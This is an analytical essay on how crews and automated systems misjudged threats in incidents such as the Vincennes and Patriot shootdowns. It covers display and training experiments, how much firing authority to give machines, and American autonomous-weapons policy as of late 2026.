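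Uneventful correct decisions rarely leave a comparable record. Cox notes that on 2 July 1988, the day before Vincennes fired, the cruiser USS Halsey warned two Iranian aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz and they turned away. If people remember that encounter, it is because of what happened the next day. Estimating how often crews in the Gulf misjudged aircraft would require records of every encounter, including those in which nobody thought a warning necessary.

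Even a complete record would provide little evidence about r, because real threats are so rare. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003. If crews had personally approved all nine engagements, that perfect score would still have had a 5 per cent chance of occurring with a crew that wrongly rejected 28 per cent of true alarms, since 0.72^9 is about 0.05. Nuclear warning provides no evidence about r, because every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false. People who doubted those alarms have always turned out to be right, but nobody knows how many true alarms the same habits would lead them to reject.

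With so few cases, misclassifying one also matters a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as an example of a crew rejecting a correct identification by Aegis, but the ship's tapes do not support this account. In a set of a dozen incidents, reclassifying it would change the apparent rate by about eight percentage points.

Exercises can provide the missing counts, because the organisers know which tracks are threats and can record every decision. But crews in an exercise expect an attack, and they usually face far more threats than they would on routine duty. People who expect threats reject fewer alarms of both kinds, so an exercise would probably understate both d and r.

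## Design changes suited to each kind of error

Each kind of error needs its own remedy, and a remedy for one can make another more likely. A better altitude display might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew already believed what their screen showed.

### Making correct data harder to misread

Admirals Fogarty and Crowe both wanted the large screens aboard Aegis ships to show altitude information. In the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, Fogarty recommended an option to display the altitude itself, while Crowe asked for a sign that a contact was "ascending" or "descending". Crowe's version is closer to what Captain Rogers needed, because a person can't recognize a descent from a single altitude reading without remembering an earlier one and comparing the two.

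At least one engineer had seen the problem more than ten years earlier. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, reports the recollections of Matt Jaffe, who worked for Aegis's main contractor, RCA, in the mid-1970s. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. He argued for an indicator of how fast a contact's altitude was changing, and says he ended up "literally screaming at my boss". Without the indicator, operators had to compare readings in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Jaffe's account calls for some caution because he is recalling an argument in which events later proved him right. But Crowe's request for a trend indicator on the large screens implies that they did not already have one, which supports that part of the account.

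Whether an up-or-down arrow would have prevented the misreading depends on what caused it. If the coordinator swapped range and altitude, an arrow would probably have helped, because an upward arrow is hard to mistake for a distance. If he saw a dive because he expected one, he might have overlooked the arrow too, but Rogers and his adviser could have seen it. If somebody looked up the old track number, the arrow would have correctly pointed down, but for an American jet more than 100 miles away. For that case, Ding suggests an alert whenever the system reassigns a track number.

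Fogarty proposed a more direct remedy for the false F-14 label, which was to make the range gate on the separate IFF unit follow whichever track the operator had selected. This should be more dependable than a warning or training, because the operator would no longer have to remember to move the gate.

Crowe also suggested that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important spoken reports, such as a report of falling altitude, particularly when they came just as the captain was about to fire. He considered it impossible to check every report in combat. Software could in principle make a similar check by monitoring the internal circuit, picking out track numbers and altitudes, and warning the captain when they contradicted the radar data. Aboard Vincennes, it would have had about twenty seconds to do this, and would have had to interpret the shouts of a man who may have been calling out ranges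 without saying that they were ranges. If it often misinterpreted reports, crews would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### What the TADMUS experiments found

The US Navy set up a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), in response to the shootdown and, according to McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, the attack on USS Stark. Early tests suggested that the Vincennes crew's mistakes were not unique to them. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced teams in a simulator mixed up track numbers and forgot whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. They also kept to their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later.

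The researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the officer who directs the ship's weapons under the captain. The display used data the ship already had. Beside the altitude figure, an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. A side view plotted the aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its history, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a contact, and the assumptions that assessment required. To call a contact a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume it was carrying a weapon.

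Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of this display with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with it and two without, in an order that varied between teams. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts in a short time.

With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not towards the end, when the threats may have become obvious. They were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats. They exchanged less sensor data by voice and had less need to clarify an aircraft's speed or altitude. This matters for Vincennes because people can pass on a wrong altitude whenever they report one aloud.

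The results are encouraging, but they do not show that the display would have prevented the shootdown. The researchers did not report how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, so there is better evidence that the display helps crews catch threats than that it helps them avoid firing on airliners. They also tested the display as a whole, so the altitude arrow's contribution is unknown. Officers rated the evidence panel highly for helping them avoid attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but they looked more often at the panels designed for a quick glance.

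The programme's final experiment combined the display with training. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure*, describe 96 naval officers in 16 teams of six. Eight teams received training in decision-making and teamwork, and their captains and tactical action officers also had the display. The other eight teams had neither. All of them ran four 30-minute scenarios. The researchers combined performance with the workload that officers reported:

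efficiency = (z_performance − z_workload) / √2

Each z is a standardised score, which gives the number of standard deviations a value is above or below the average. A positive result means performance was high relative to workload.

| Average efficiency | Display and training | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and tactical action officer | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| The other four team members | −0.05 | 0.08 |
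| Detecting and prioritising aircraft | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Planning and carrying out responses | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Correct actions taken on time | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Correct actions taken late | 0.14 | −0.18 |

Only the two officers with the display benefited clearly. The last two rows are less reassuring for air defence. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the trained teams were more deliberate but better, because their advantage lay mainly in actions that were correct but late. A late warning to an aircraft is usually better than none, but it may not help a captain who has under a minute to decide. The evidence for this pattern is also fairly weak, since the overall test for an effect of timing was not significant.

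The researchers could not assign officers to the two groups at random, and the design cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999), a plan for the experiment, mentions five pilot teams that used the display without the training, but the later analysis compares only the other two groups.

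### Helping a crew question a false classification

A crew that follows a false classification has usually read the screen correctly. Displaying the classification more clearly would only make it more convincing, so design changes have to make it more accurate or give the crew reasons to question it.

The first option is to narrow the software's criteria, as the RAF board wanted for Patriot. If the criteria had described only the anti-radiation missiles Iraq was thought to have, fewer aircraft would have matched them. Narrower criteria reduce false alarms without missing more threats, provided the intelligence is right. In 1982, software limited to the weapons that British intelligence thought Argentina's jets could carry might have excluded the missile that hit HMS Sheffield.

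Another option is to show the crew why the software chose a label. No published test has tried the TADMUS evidence panel with a Patriot crew, but the Tornado case suggests what it could do. A list of reasons would have included the track's descent and its missing IFF reply. It could also have stated that the missing reply mattered only on the assumption that a friendly aircraft would have answered. The crew would still have needed a way to test that assumption, such as a data link to someone who knew which aircraft were returning.

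Crews also need practice with false alarms. Fogarty recommended that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civil IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. When exercises include no harmless aircraft, crews learn to treat everything that approaches as a threat. According to Ding, a congressional audit published three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown found that crews in Aegis tests could predict roughly where and when the simulated threats would appear. Passing such a test is weak evidence of how a crew would treat an unexpected airliner.

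### What the Army changed after 2003

The US Army adopted several of these remedies for Patriot after the shootdowns. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Trainees now learn how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications.

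Hawley nevertheless judged in 2017 that the changes fell short. Training was not much longer than before, and most of the new material had been added to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In tests of software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for.

That last observation is the most worrying, because it suggests that crews had learned to recognise the particular errors of 2003 without becoming much better at spotting new ones. However, Hawley gives no counts, so we cannot tell whether such incidents had become rarer. He had also recommended some of the training changes the Army did not make, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

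His own argument implies that longer training would only partly solve the problem. He thinks people are very bad at monitoring an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which crews most need to intervene are the hardest to reproduce.

Ding quotes the Defense Science Board as wanting "more operator involvement and control in the functioning of a Patriot battery". More control would help only if operators also had information the software lacked.

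Ding traces the problem back to how the military buys software. Contractors typically set the requirements first, and operators try the system only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. He thinks the later fixes to Patriot's software did not change this process. Hawley makes the same complaint, but Ding relies heavily on Hawley's work and interviews, so the two are not fully independent sources.

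As a contrast, Ding describes a flight-planning tool that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked with users throughout, and when too many flights overloaded it, they fixed it within 12 hours. This is only one success, and the tool's failures would have stranded or diverted aircraft, not shot them down. A Patriot crew could not have waited 12 hours for a correction, but users who tried the system early in its development might have found the fault before the war.

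### Checking a strategic warning

Missile-warning crews cannot see a reported threat for themselves either, but they usually have more time than a ship's captain to check a different kind of sensor. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite, but it does not produce a radar echo. The Soviet Union's additional satellite over the Atlantic offered narrower protection. It could expose a false alarm caused by a reflection visible from only one angle, but a fault in shared software could still have affected both satellites.

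A radar provides an independent check, but it detects a missile much later in its flight, which leaves less time to respond. A second sensor is also little help when the object is real but harmless. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 had a real exhaust plume, so an infrared satellite could have confirmed the launch without showing that it was peaceful. Russia needed to know the rocket's purpose, and advance notice that reached the radar crews would have been more useful than another sensor.

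The American false warnings of June 1980 came from a fault in the link from NORAD to the other command posts, so more sensors would not have prevented them. The person who reads the warning therefore needs independent data that arrives by a separate route, as some did in 1980.

While officers check a warning, they can take reversible precautions, such as starting a bomber's engines. Launching a command aircraft is less reversible, because an adversary may see it take off and respond before it lands.

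A reversible step also needs a clear rule for reversing it. On 6 June 1980, a better rule would have let Strategic Air Command's officers stand down once the sensors showed no attack and NORAD confirmed there was none, even if the faulty display still showed one.

The order to bring Patriot's launchers to ready before the F/A-18 shootdown sounded reversible but was not. A safe design would require separate actions to prepare a weapon and to fire it. These arguments rest on a handful of incidents, not on experiments, though the physical differences between sensors are well understood.

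### Making a warning harder to dismiss

If Lieutenant Tyler had seen an estimated count of the aircraft approaching Oahu beside the number of bombers due that morning, he would have had a better chance of noticing the mismatch. Someone would have had to give him the expected number of bombers as well as the radar plot.

HMS Invincible's controllers might have benefited from a display that separated radar contacts, many of which had been false, from intercepted transmissions like those HMS Glasgow reported. The TADMUS evidence panel might also have helped, because it listed the evidence against treating a contact as harmless.

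A system could also ask anyone who dismisses an alarm to record why. The most useful entry would name a fact that could change, such as "no other sign of attack". When Glasgow's report arrived seven minutes later, the system could have shown the controllers the earlier contact again and indicated that their reason no longer held. The TADMUS display had a simpler version of this, which put a coloured marker on a track when something had happened since the officer last looked at it, but the officer did not have to give a reason for ignoring it.

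Recording reasons takes time, so it would suit a command centre with several minutes to decide better than a ship under attack. A busy crew might also soon start choosing the first item on a menu without thinking. Even if the records never changed a decision at the time, they would show how many alarms people dismissed and how many of those were real, which collections of famous incidents don't show.

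The best experimental evidence that a design change can reduce dismissals is the TADMUS finding that teams with the display defended themselves in time more often. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure whether teams had noticed a threat and dismissed it or had missed it.

### When one remedy causes another error

Teaching crews that their system is often wrong will make them reject more alarms, both false and true. Hawley, who criticised the Army for trusting Patriot too much, also warns against trusting it too little, because operators who insist on checking each ballistic missile could be overwhelmed if many arrive at once. He points out that the Air Force's restrictions after the second shootdown left too little time to engage most ballistic missiles. The restrictions did no visible harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

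The Patriot officers who distrusted their system and held fire at fifteen apparently false missiles might also have held fire at fifteen real ones. Training should therefore teach crews what a false track looks like and when it tends to appear, because general warnings about unreliable machines don't help them tell false tracks from real ones.

The opposite remedy, prompting people to accept the machine's data, also leads them to accept its errors. An alert that compared spoken reports with the display would have helped aboard Vincennes, but in the missile unit that shot down Flight 752 it would have confirmed the operator's false belief that the airliner was coming from the west. Even aboard Vincennes, the alert would have supported the mistaken F-14 report if it had checked speech against the labels in Aegis, because an operator had typed that label in. The alert should compare speech only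 with sensor readings, though even those can be wrong if someone has set up the sensor badly.

Prompts about what to do next have a similar risk. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare*, tested this with 16 US Navy officers. They looked at printed screens showing eight aircraft, five labelled as probably commercial and three as probably hostile, and had 15 seconds to give an order. Each screen also listed possible responses. In one condition, the same full list appeared for every aircraft. In another, the list depended on the label, and an aircraft labelled as probably commercial had only five mild, defensive options. The officers knew that the lists were suggestions and that they could give any other order.

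The shorter list led officers to order milder responses to the supposedly commercial aircraft but did not change how threatening they thought the aircraft were. It influenced officers with long experience of air warfare as much as the others, although eight people in each group are too few to rule out a modest difference. The list made no significant difference for the hostile aircraft, although an earlier experiment by the same researcher had found an effect for both types.

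This is an easy way to protect airliners when the label is right, but if an attacker is flying like an airliner, the list steers officers away from the response they need. The finding also complicates the case for showing a crew the evidence behind a label, because an officer may assess the evidence independently and still choose from the options listed for that label. St. John also tried a full list with the recommended options in colour, which hid nothing from officers, but they responded much as they did to the plain full list.

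Each extra alert can make the others harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues describe the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice disrupted the airliner's speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the aircraft and, partly because so many other alerts were appearing, did not recognise the stall even though a warning was sounding. Ding reports a similar problem aboard the destroyer USS John S. McCain, whose crew ignored fault notices on a crowded navigation display before a fatal collision in 2017. If designers add a warning for each past accident, the resulting clutter could cause another.

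### Comparing Army and Navy practice

Organisations can also try to set the right level of trust through their rules and training. In a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems offer similar degrees of automation, but by their account the Army tended to trust the machine, while the Navy tended to trust its sailors.

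The evidence about the Army is fairly good. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and the Army's own investigators criticised the training as rote. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, even when Aegis could do so itself. The CSET paper concludes that neither approach removes the risk, since both services have shot down aircraft by mistake.

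That conclusion is sound, but Aegis's record does not fit the contrast well. Vincennes is the main example of the Navy's supposed bias towards people, yet nobody aboard is known to have distrusted Aegis.

A crew's doubt about a machine protects an aircraft only if the crew has a safer option than firing. The 1991 training manual that CSET quotes as evidence of the Navy's scepticism warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and advises sending friendly aircraft to look at a silent contact. But if time is short, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". In an emergency, then, a Navy crew was to treat a missing reply much as Patriot's software did, despite knowing that the equipment might be at fault.

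The USS Gettysburg incident, a month after CSET published its comparison, fits that comparison only in part. Sailors, rather than software, apparently mistook the F/A-18s for missiles, which is consistent with a service that leaves identification to people. But Navy investigators also found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology, the failing CSET associates with the Army. The crew could have made the same mistake even under a policy of trusting people over machines, because they did not know that their IFF was failing that evening.

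## How much firing authority to give machines

Besides deciding how far crews should trust a machine, a military can limit what the machine can do. Broadly, it can authorise a machine to inform people, block a shot that a person has ordered, fire unless a person stops it, or fire with no chance for anyone to intervene.

The table lists incidents that each kind of authority could plausibly have affected. The listings are informed guesses, because crews with a different machine would also have behaved differently.

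| Authority | What it might have prevented | What it would have left unchanged or made worse |
|---|---|---|
| To inform only | The F/A-18 shootdown, 2003, because lifting standby would not have released a missile | The Tornado shootdown, 2003, because a person approved the shot. Missile defence would also have been slower |
| To block a human shot | The Vincennes shootdown, 1988, and the loss of Flight 752, 2020 | The Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, if the block relied on IFF. A block could also stop a justified shot |
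| To fire unless stopped | The hit on HMS Sheffield, 1982, if the machine could launch only chaff | The F/A-18 shootdown, which this setting made possible |
| To fire alone | None clearly | Both Patriot shootdowns, and the false nuclear warnings of 1980 and 1983 if the machines had controlled weapons |

### Blocking a shot

When Captain Rogers turned his firing key, Aegis was tracking an aircraft that was climbing at about 380 knots and answering only in an IFF mode that civil aircraft use. Software that blocked firing at such a target would have saved Flight 655. It would also have protected an attacker, because Iranian military aircraft could answer in the same mode. A block that the captain could override would have been safer for the ship. The system could have held the missile, shown him that the target was climbing, and fired if he turned the key again. Whether he would have turned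 it again depends on how much the false altitude report influenced him, and Admiral Crowe and General Crist disagreed about that.

A block on firing also works only if the evidence it uses is reliable. According to retired captain Kevin Eyer, Gettysburg's missile system already had a block that relied on IFF, but the IFF faults disabled it. The same block on Patriot would not have saved the Tornado, whose IFF was probably not working.

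A different kind of lock, a launcher that needs a code from the coordination centre, would have stopped the Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752. His procedures did not allow him to fire without reaching the centre, but he was physically able to. The preliminary command that Soviet nuclear forces needed in 1983 was a comparable lock. Such a lock is riskier for air defence, because an enemy could disarm a battery by jamming its radio. Forces that plan to absorb an attack before retaliating can better tolerate the delay of waiting for authorisation.

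### Firing without approval

A machine that can fire without approval is only as safe as its criteria for choosing targets. Aegis's automatic rule for marking tracks as assumed enemy covered only objects flying far higher and faster than an airliner. If Vincennes had fired only on tracks that met this rule, it would not have shot down Flight 655, but it would also have ignored a real F-14 on the same path. Patriot's criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land, so letting the battery fire without approval would not have saved the aircraft. Without a crew to make a second IFF query, the battery might have fired sooner.

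Automatic defence is easier to justify when a mistake kills nobody. If HMS Sheffield had launched chaff automatically on HMS Glasgow's warning, the chaff might have drawn the missile away. But Sheffield had little chaff, and the earlier false reports of the same radar could have led an automatic launcher to use it up before the real attack.

### The case for giving machines more authority

The roboticist Ronald Arkin cites Vincennes to argue that machines could avoid some human errors, and the incident suits his argument well. A computer that reads altitude from its own track data will not confuse it with range during a gun battle, and the expectation of an attack on a holiday weekend will not affect its assessment unless somebody programs that in. A machine also has no life to protect. The crew that fired on the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, whereas an unmanned battery could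 have risked waiting to see whether the classification changed.

Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, argues in *Trust in the Machine* that American policy on human judgment wrongly assumes people will have time to use it. She imagines the destroyer USS Nitze sailing past a Chinese-held reef with Aegis set to require an operator's permission to fire. Supersonic missiles appear, the crew has less than five seconds to react after the alarm, and the ship's interceptors launch too late. She thinks more automation could improve both self-defence and compliance with the law of war if crews find the machine predictable and can trace how it reaches its decisions.

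In Montgomery's fictional scenario, the missiles are real. If the track had been false, an Aegis system set to fire automatically would have fired close to Chinese forces, and she warns that China could mistake an accidental launch for an attack. Automatic fire makes sense once a ship is certain that it is under attack, but the captain has to choose the setting before then.

Vincennes also only partly supports Arkin. Aegis had the altitude right but could not tell an airliner from a fighter. To fire by itself, it would have had to classify the aircraft, the step Patriot's software got wrong. The incident is good evidence for letting a machine correct or block people, but weak evidence for letting it choose targets.

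### The case for human judgment

Paul Scharre, who helped set Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, uses the Petrov and Patriot cases to argue for human judgment. People can draw on knowledge that the designers never gave the machine, such as Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles.

Scharre is also concerned with how much damage a fault can do before anyone corrects it. A 2026 policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) summarises his work. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for approval of each target. A supervised weapon keeps going until someone intervenes, and a fully autonomous one acts too fast or too far away for anyone to intervene in time.

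Echo Battery saw fifteen false missiles in 2003. If Riggs's sources were right that the tracks were friendly aircraft, a battery firing automatically could have shot down several before anyone realised that the software was wrong. Echo's officers only had to stop one fault from causing the same error repeatedly, which did not require them to be better than the software at classifying a given track.

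In a passage that ARI quotes, Scharre adds that human approval often adds little delay, because a homing missile steers itself and the person only has to authorise the target. That is plausible for a single aircraft but less so for a salvo of ballistic missiles.

Scharre's examples give his argument mixed support. Lieutenant Tyler on Oahu and the controllers aboard HMS Invincible also used outside knowledge, and it led them to dismiss real attacks. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so the F/A-18 is better evidence for Scharre. Requiring approval for each target would have prevented that launch, which the tactical director apparently did not intend. In his preface to Hawley's paper, Scharre attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

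### When a human in the loop adds little

Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years, American rules required "positive human control" of automated air defences without clearly defining it. Developers and commanders claimed to meet the requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He places current systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation.

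In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Kahn, who also co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, gives an example in which human control is more dangerous. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft.

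The example shows that human control is not always safer, but that lesson does not apply easily to air defence. Catapult launches are much alike, engineers understand the physics, and no enemy is trying to deceive the computer, whereas none of this is true of identifying aircraft in a war.

Podvig makes a similar argument about missile warning in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. He asks what would have happened in 1980 if the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might have settled nothing, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment.

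Those officers had plenty of practice assessing possible threats. In 1979 and 1980 the command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year and judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening to North America. But according to the Senate report that Podvig uses, these conferences began with a real physical signal, so they did little to prepare anyone for a computer reporting missiles that did not exist.

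This argument could justify removing people as easily as training them better, but its proponents do not propose removing them. Podvig calls keeping people in the loop vital but warns against overestimating what they can do. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, provided that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and practise on hard cases.

The argument also understates what some crews achieved, such as the officers of Alpha and Echo batteries who held fire in 2003.

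### The cost of withdrawing Patriot's authority

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing at any target its controllers had not specifically authorised, even one heading for the battery itself. Hawley thinks this in effect "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can. Similar restrictions were still in place when he wrote in 2017.

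The decision did no visible harm because it came so late. If it had applied from the first day of the war, it would probably have saved both aircraft and the three airmen. But approval could also have come too late to stop many of the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed, but a single hit on a crowded base could have killed more than three.

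A narrower restriction would have weakened defenses less. Iraq reportedly fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so withdrawing only the authority to fire at targets classified as anti-radiation missiles would have saved the Tornado without letting any real threat through. Commanders could not have been sure at the time that Iraq would fire none. The restriction also would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified it as a ballistic missile, the target against which a battery most needs to fire quickly.

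The Air Force moved firing authority from one group to another that presumably knew more about where friendly aircraft were flying. This could have improved decisions only when there was time to ask the second group. In some cases, the same information could have reached the battery over a data link, without the delay of requesting permission.

### Time, ambiguity, reversibility and evidence

The case for letting a machine fire is strongest when there is little time to decide and little doubt about the target. Both conditions hold when ballistic missiles are falling on an area with no friendly aircraft nearby, so it is reasonable to let the machine fire unless a person stops it. Over Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews faced apparently urgent tracks in crowded airspace, and neither they nor the software could reliably tell aircraft from missiles. Better planning of the routes that aircraft used to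 return might have prevented more errors than giving the machine more or less authority.

A rule that gives the machine firing authority whenever time is short has a serious flaw, because a false missile track makes time look short when it isn't. This happened to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

Machines can safely have more freedom over actions that people can undo. Patriot operators could abort an interceptor in flight, so a launch was partly reversible, but only if someone learned of the mistake while the missile was still in the air. The missiles that hit the F/A-18 may have been in view for less than ten seconds.

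Independent evidence is hardest to get when communications fail, because losing contact removes a source of information as well as a source of permission. ARI considers such failures the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a drone is useless if it has to wait for an operator it cannot reach. But the units that shot down the Tornado and Flight 752 both had trouble reaching higher command. Echo Battery's officers had also lost contact and still held fire, but they had strong reasons to distrust their screens.

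ARI also warns that systems built with machine learning can fail without warning when conditions differ from their training data. Its example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in images. Maven's early training images came from the Middle East, and it was of little use in Ukraine until the military added satellite images of the country. People wrote Patriot's rules by hand, but the Army still ran into trouble when it used logic from a nuclear missile defence system in crowded airspace. With either kind of software, authority that is reasonable in one place may therefore be unsafe in another.

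### American rules in late 2026

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Commanders and operators must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The official who presented the revision told reporters that it does not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense).

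Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That includes weapons that fire unless a person stops them as well as weapons that fire on their own. But the directive might not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. The crew had completed its training, judged the track hostile, approved the shot and complied with the rules of engagement.

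CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. That deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be the latest published. The memorandum also bars companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

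*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants them to cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the strike. The Tornado shootdown supports that proposal, because Patriot's classification of the aircraft strongly influenced the decision to fire, even though a person took the shot.

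In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would need human supervision, a way to stop them, manual control as a fail-safe and records of how they selected targets. The committee also endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December, so the committee's rules were not yet law.

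A way to stop the system would have added little in 2003, because Patriot already had one. The more useful provision is a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Crews in Kuwait could have learned from such a record about the false missile tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen. The committee also wanted the Pentagon's operational testing office to check systems in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

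The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. It plans to have a new command for drones and other unmanned systems operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

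### Nuclear commitments and international talks

Governments have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in 2023 that AI should not be "in the loop" or decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would turn the American position into law by banning AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI for nuclear targeting, though a separate Senate bill proposed doing so.

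These promises would not have affected the false alarms of 1980 and 1983, when people already made the decisions and the machines only supplied information. A ban on launch by machine is still worthwhile, because a machine with that authority could have turned either false alarm into a war. But a ban does not improve the information that reaches the people who decide.

International talks on other autonomous weapons have produced less agreement. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that governments still had not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon for such talks. A United Nations expert group has been negotiating from a "rolling text", a draft that it keeps revising. Kahn points out that both this draft and the non-binding, American-led Political Declaration on military AI mention automation bias. This is an improvement on simply requiring a person to be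 present, but it does not give a crew more time or better information.

### Certifying systems before the Pentagon buys them

In its 2026 paper, ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon fires at people or at targets with people in them. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, and defences that could not tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI argues that people need at least three seconds to understand a situation and benefit little from more than about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task was easier than identifying an aircraft.

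A five-second pause would have changed little in the incidents described here. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the Iranian operator took about 45 seconds. A short pause might have let someone check the speed of the F/A-18's track, but a battery defending against ballistic missiles would probably have been exempt from the requirement. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training and a display that shows the basis for the machine's recommendation.

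Its other proposal is more promising. Before awarding a contract for an AI system, the Pentagon would have to certify that the system met standards for robustness, human oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. Each system would come with a document listing its training data, its known failures, the conditions in which testers had validated it and the uses it was unsuitable for. Such a document for Patriot could have recorded that tests in the 1990s had shown a risk to friendly aircraft.

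But the Army already had those test results and left the misclassifications out of operators' training. A certificate would have helped only if it had reached the crews or led commanders to restrict what the batteries could fire at. It also would not have covered faults that arose in service, such as Gettysburg's failing IFF and the misaligned Iranian radar.

The timing of certification is another weakness. The Pentagon often awards a contract before the contractor has built the system, so there may be little to test. Systems also change after purchase. The Army upgraded Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles after the original contract, so a certificate from that contract would have described a different weapon from the one the Army took to Iraq. To be useful, certification would have to be repeated before the system entered service and after each major change to its software or mission.
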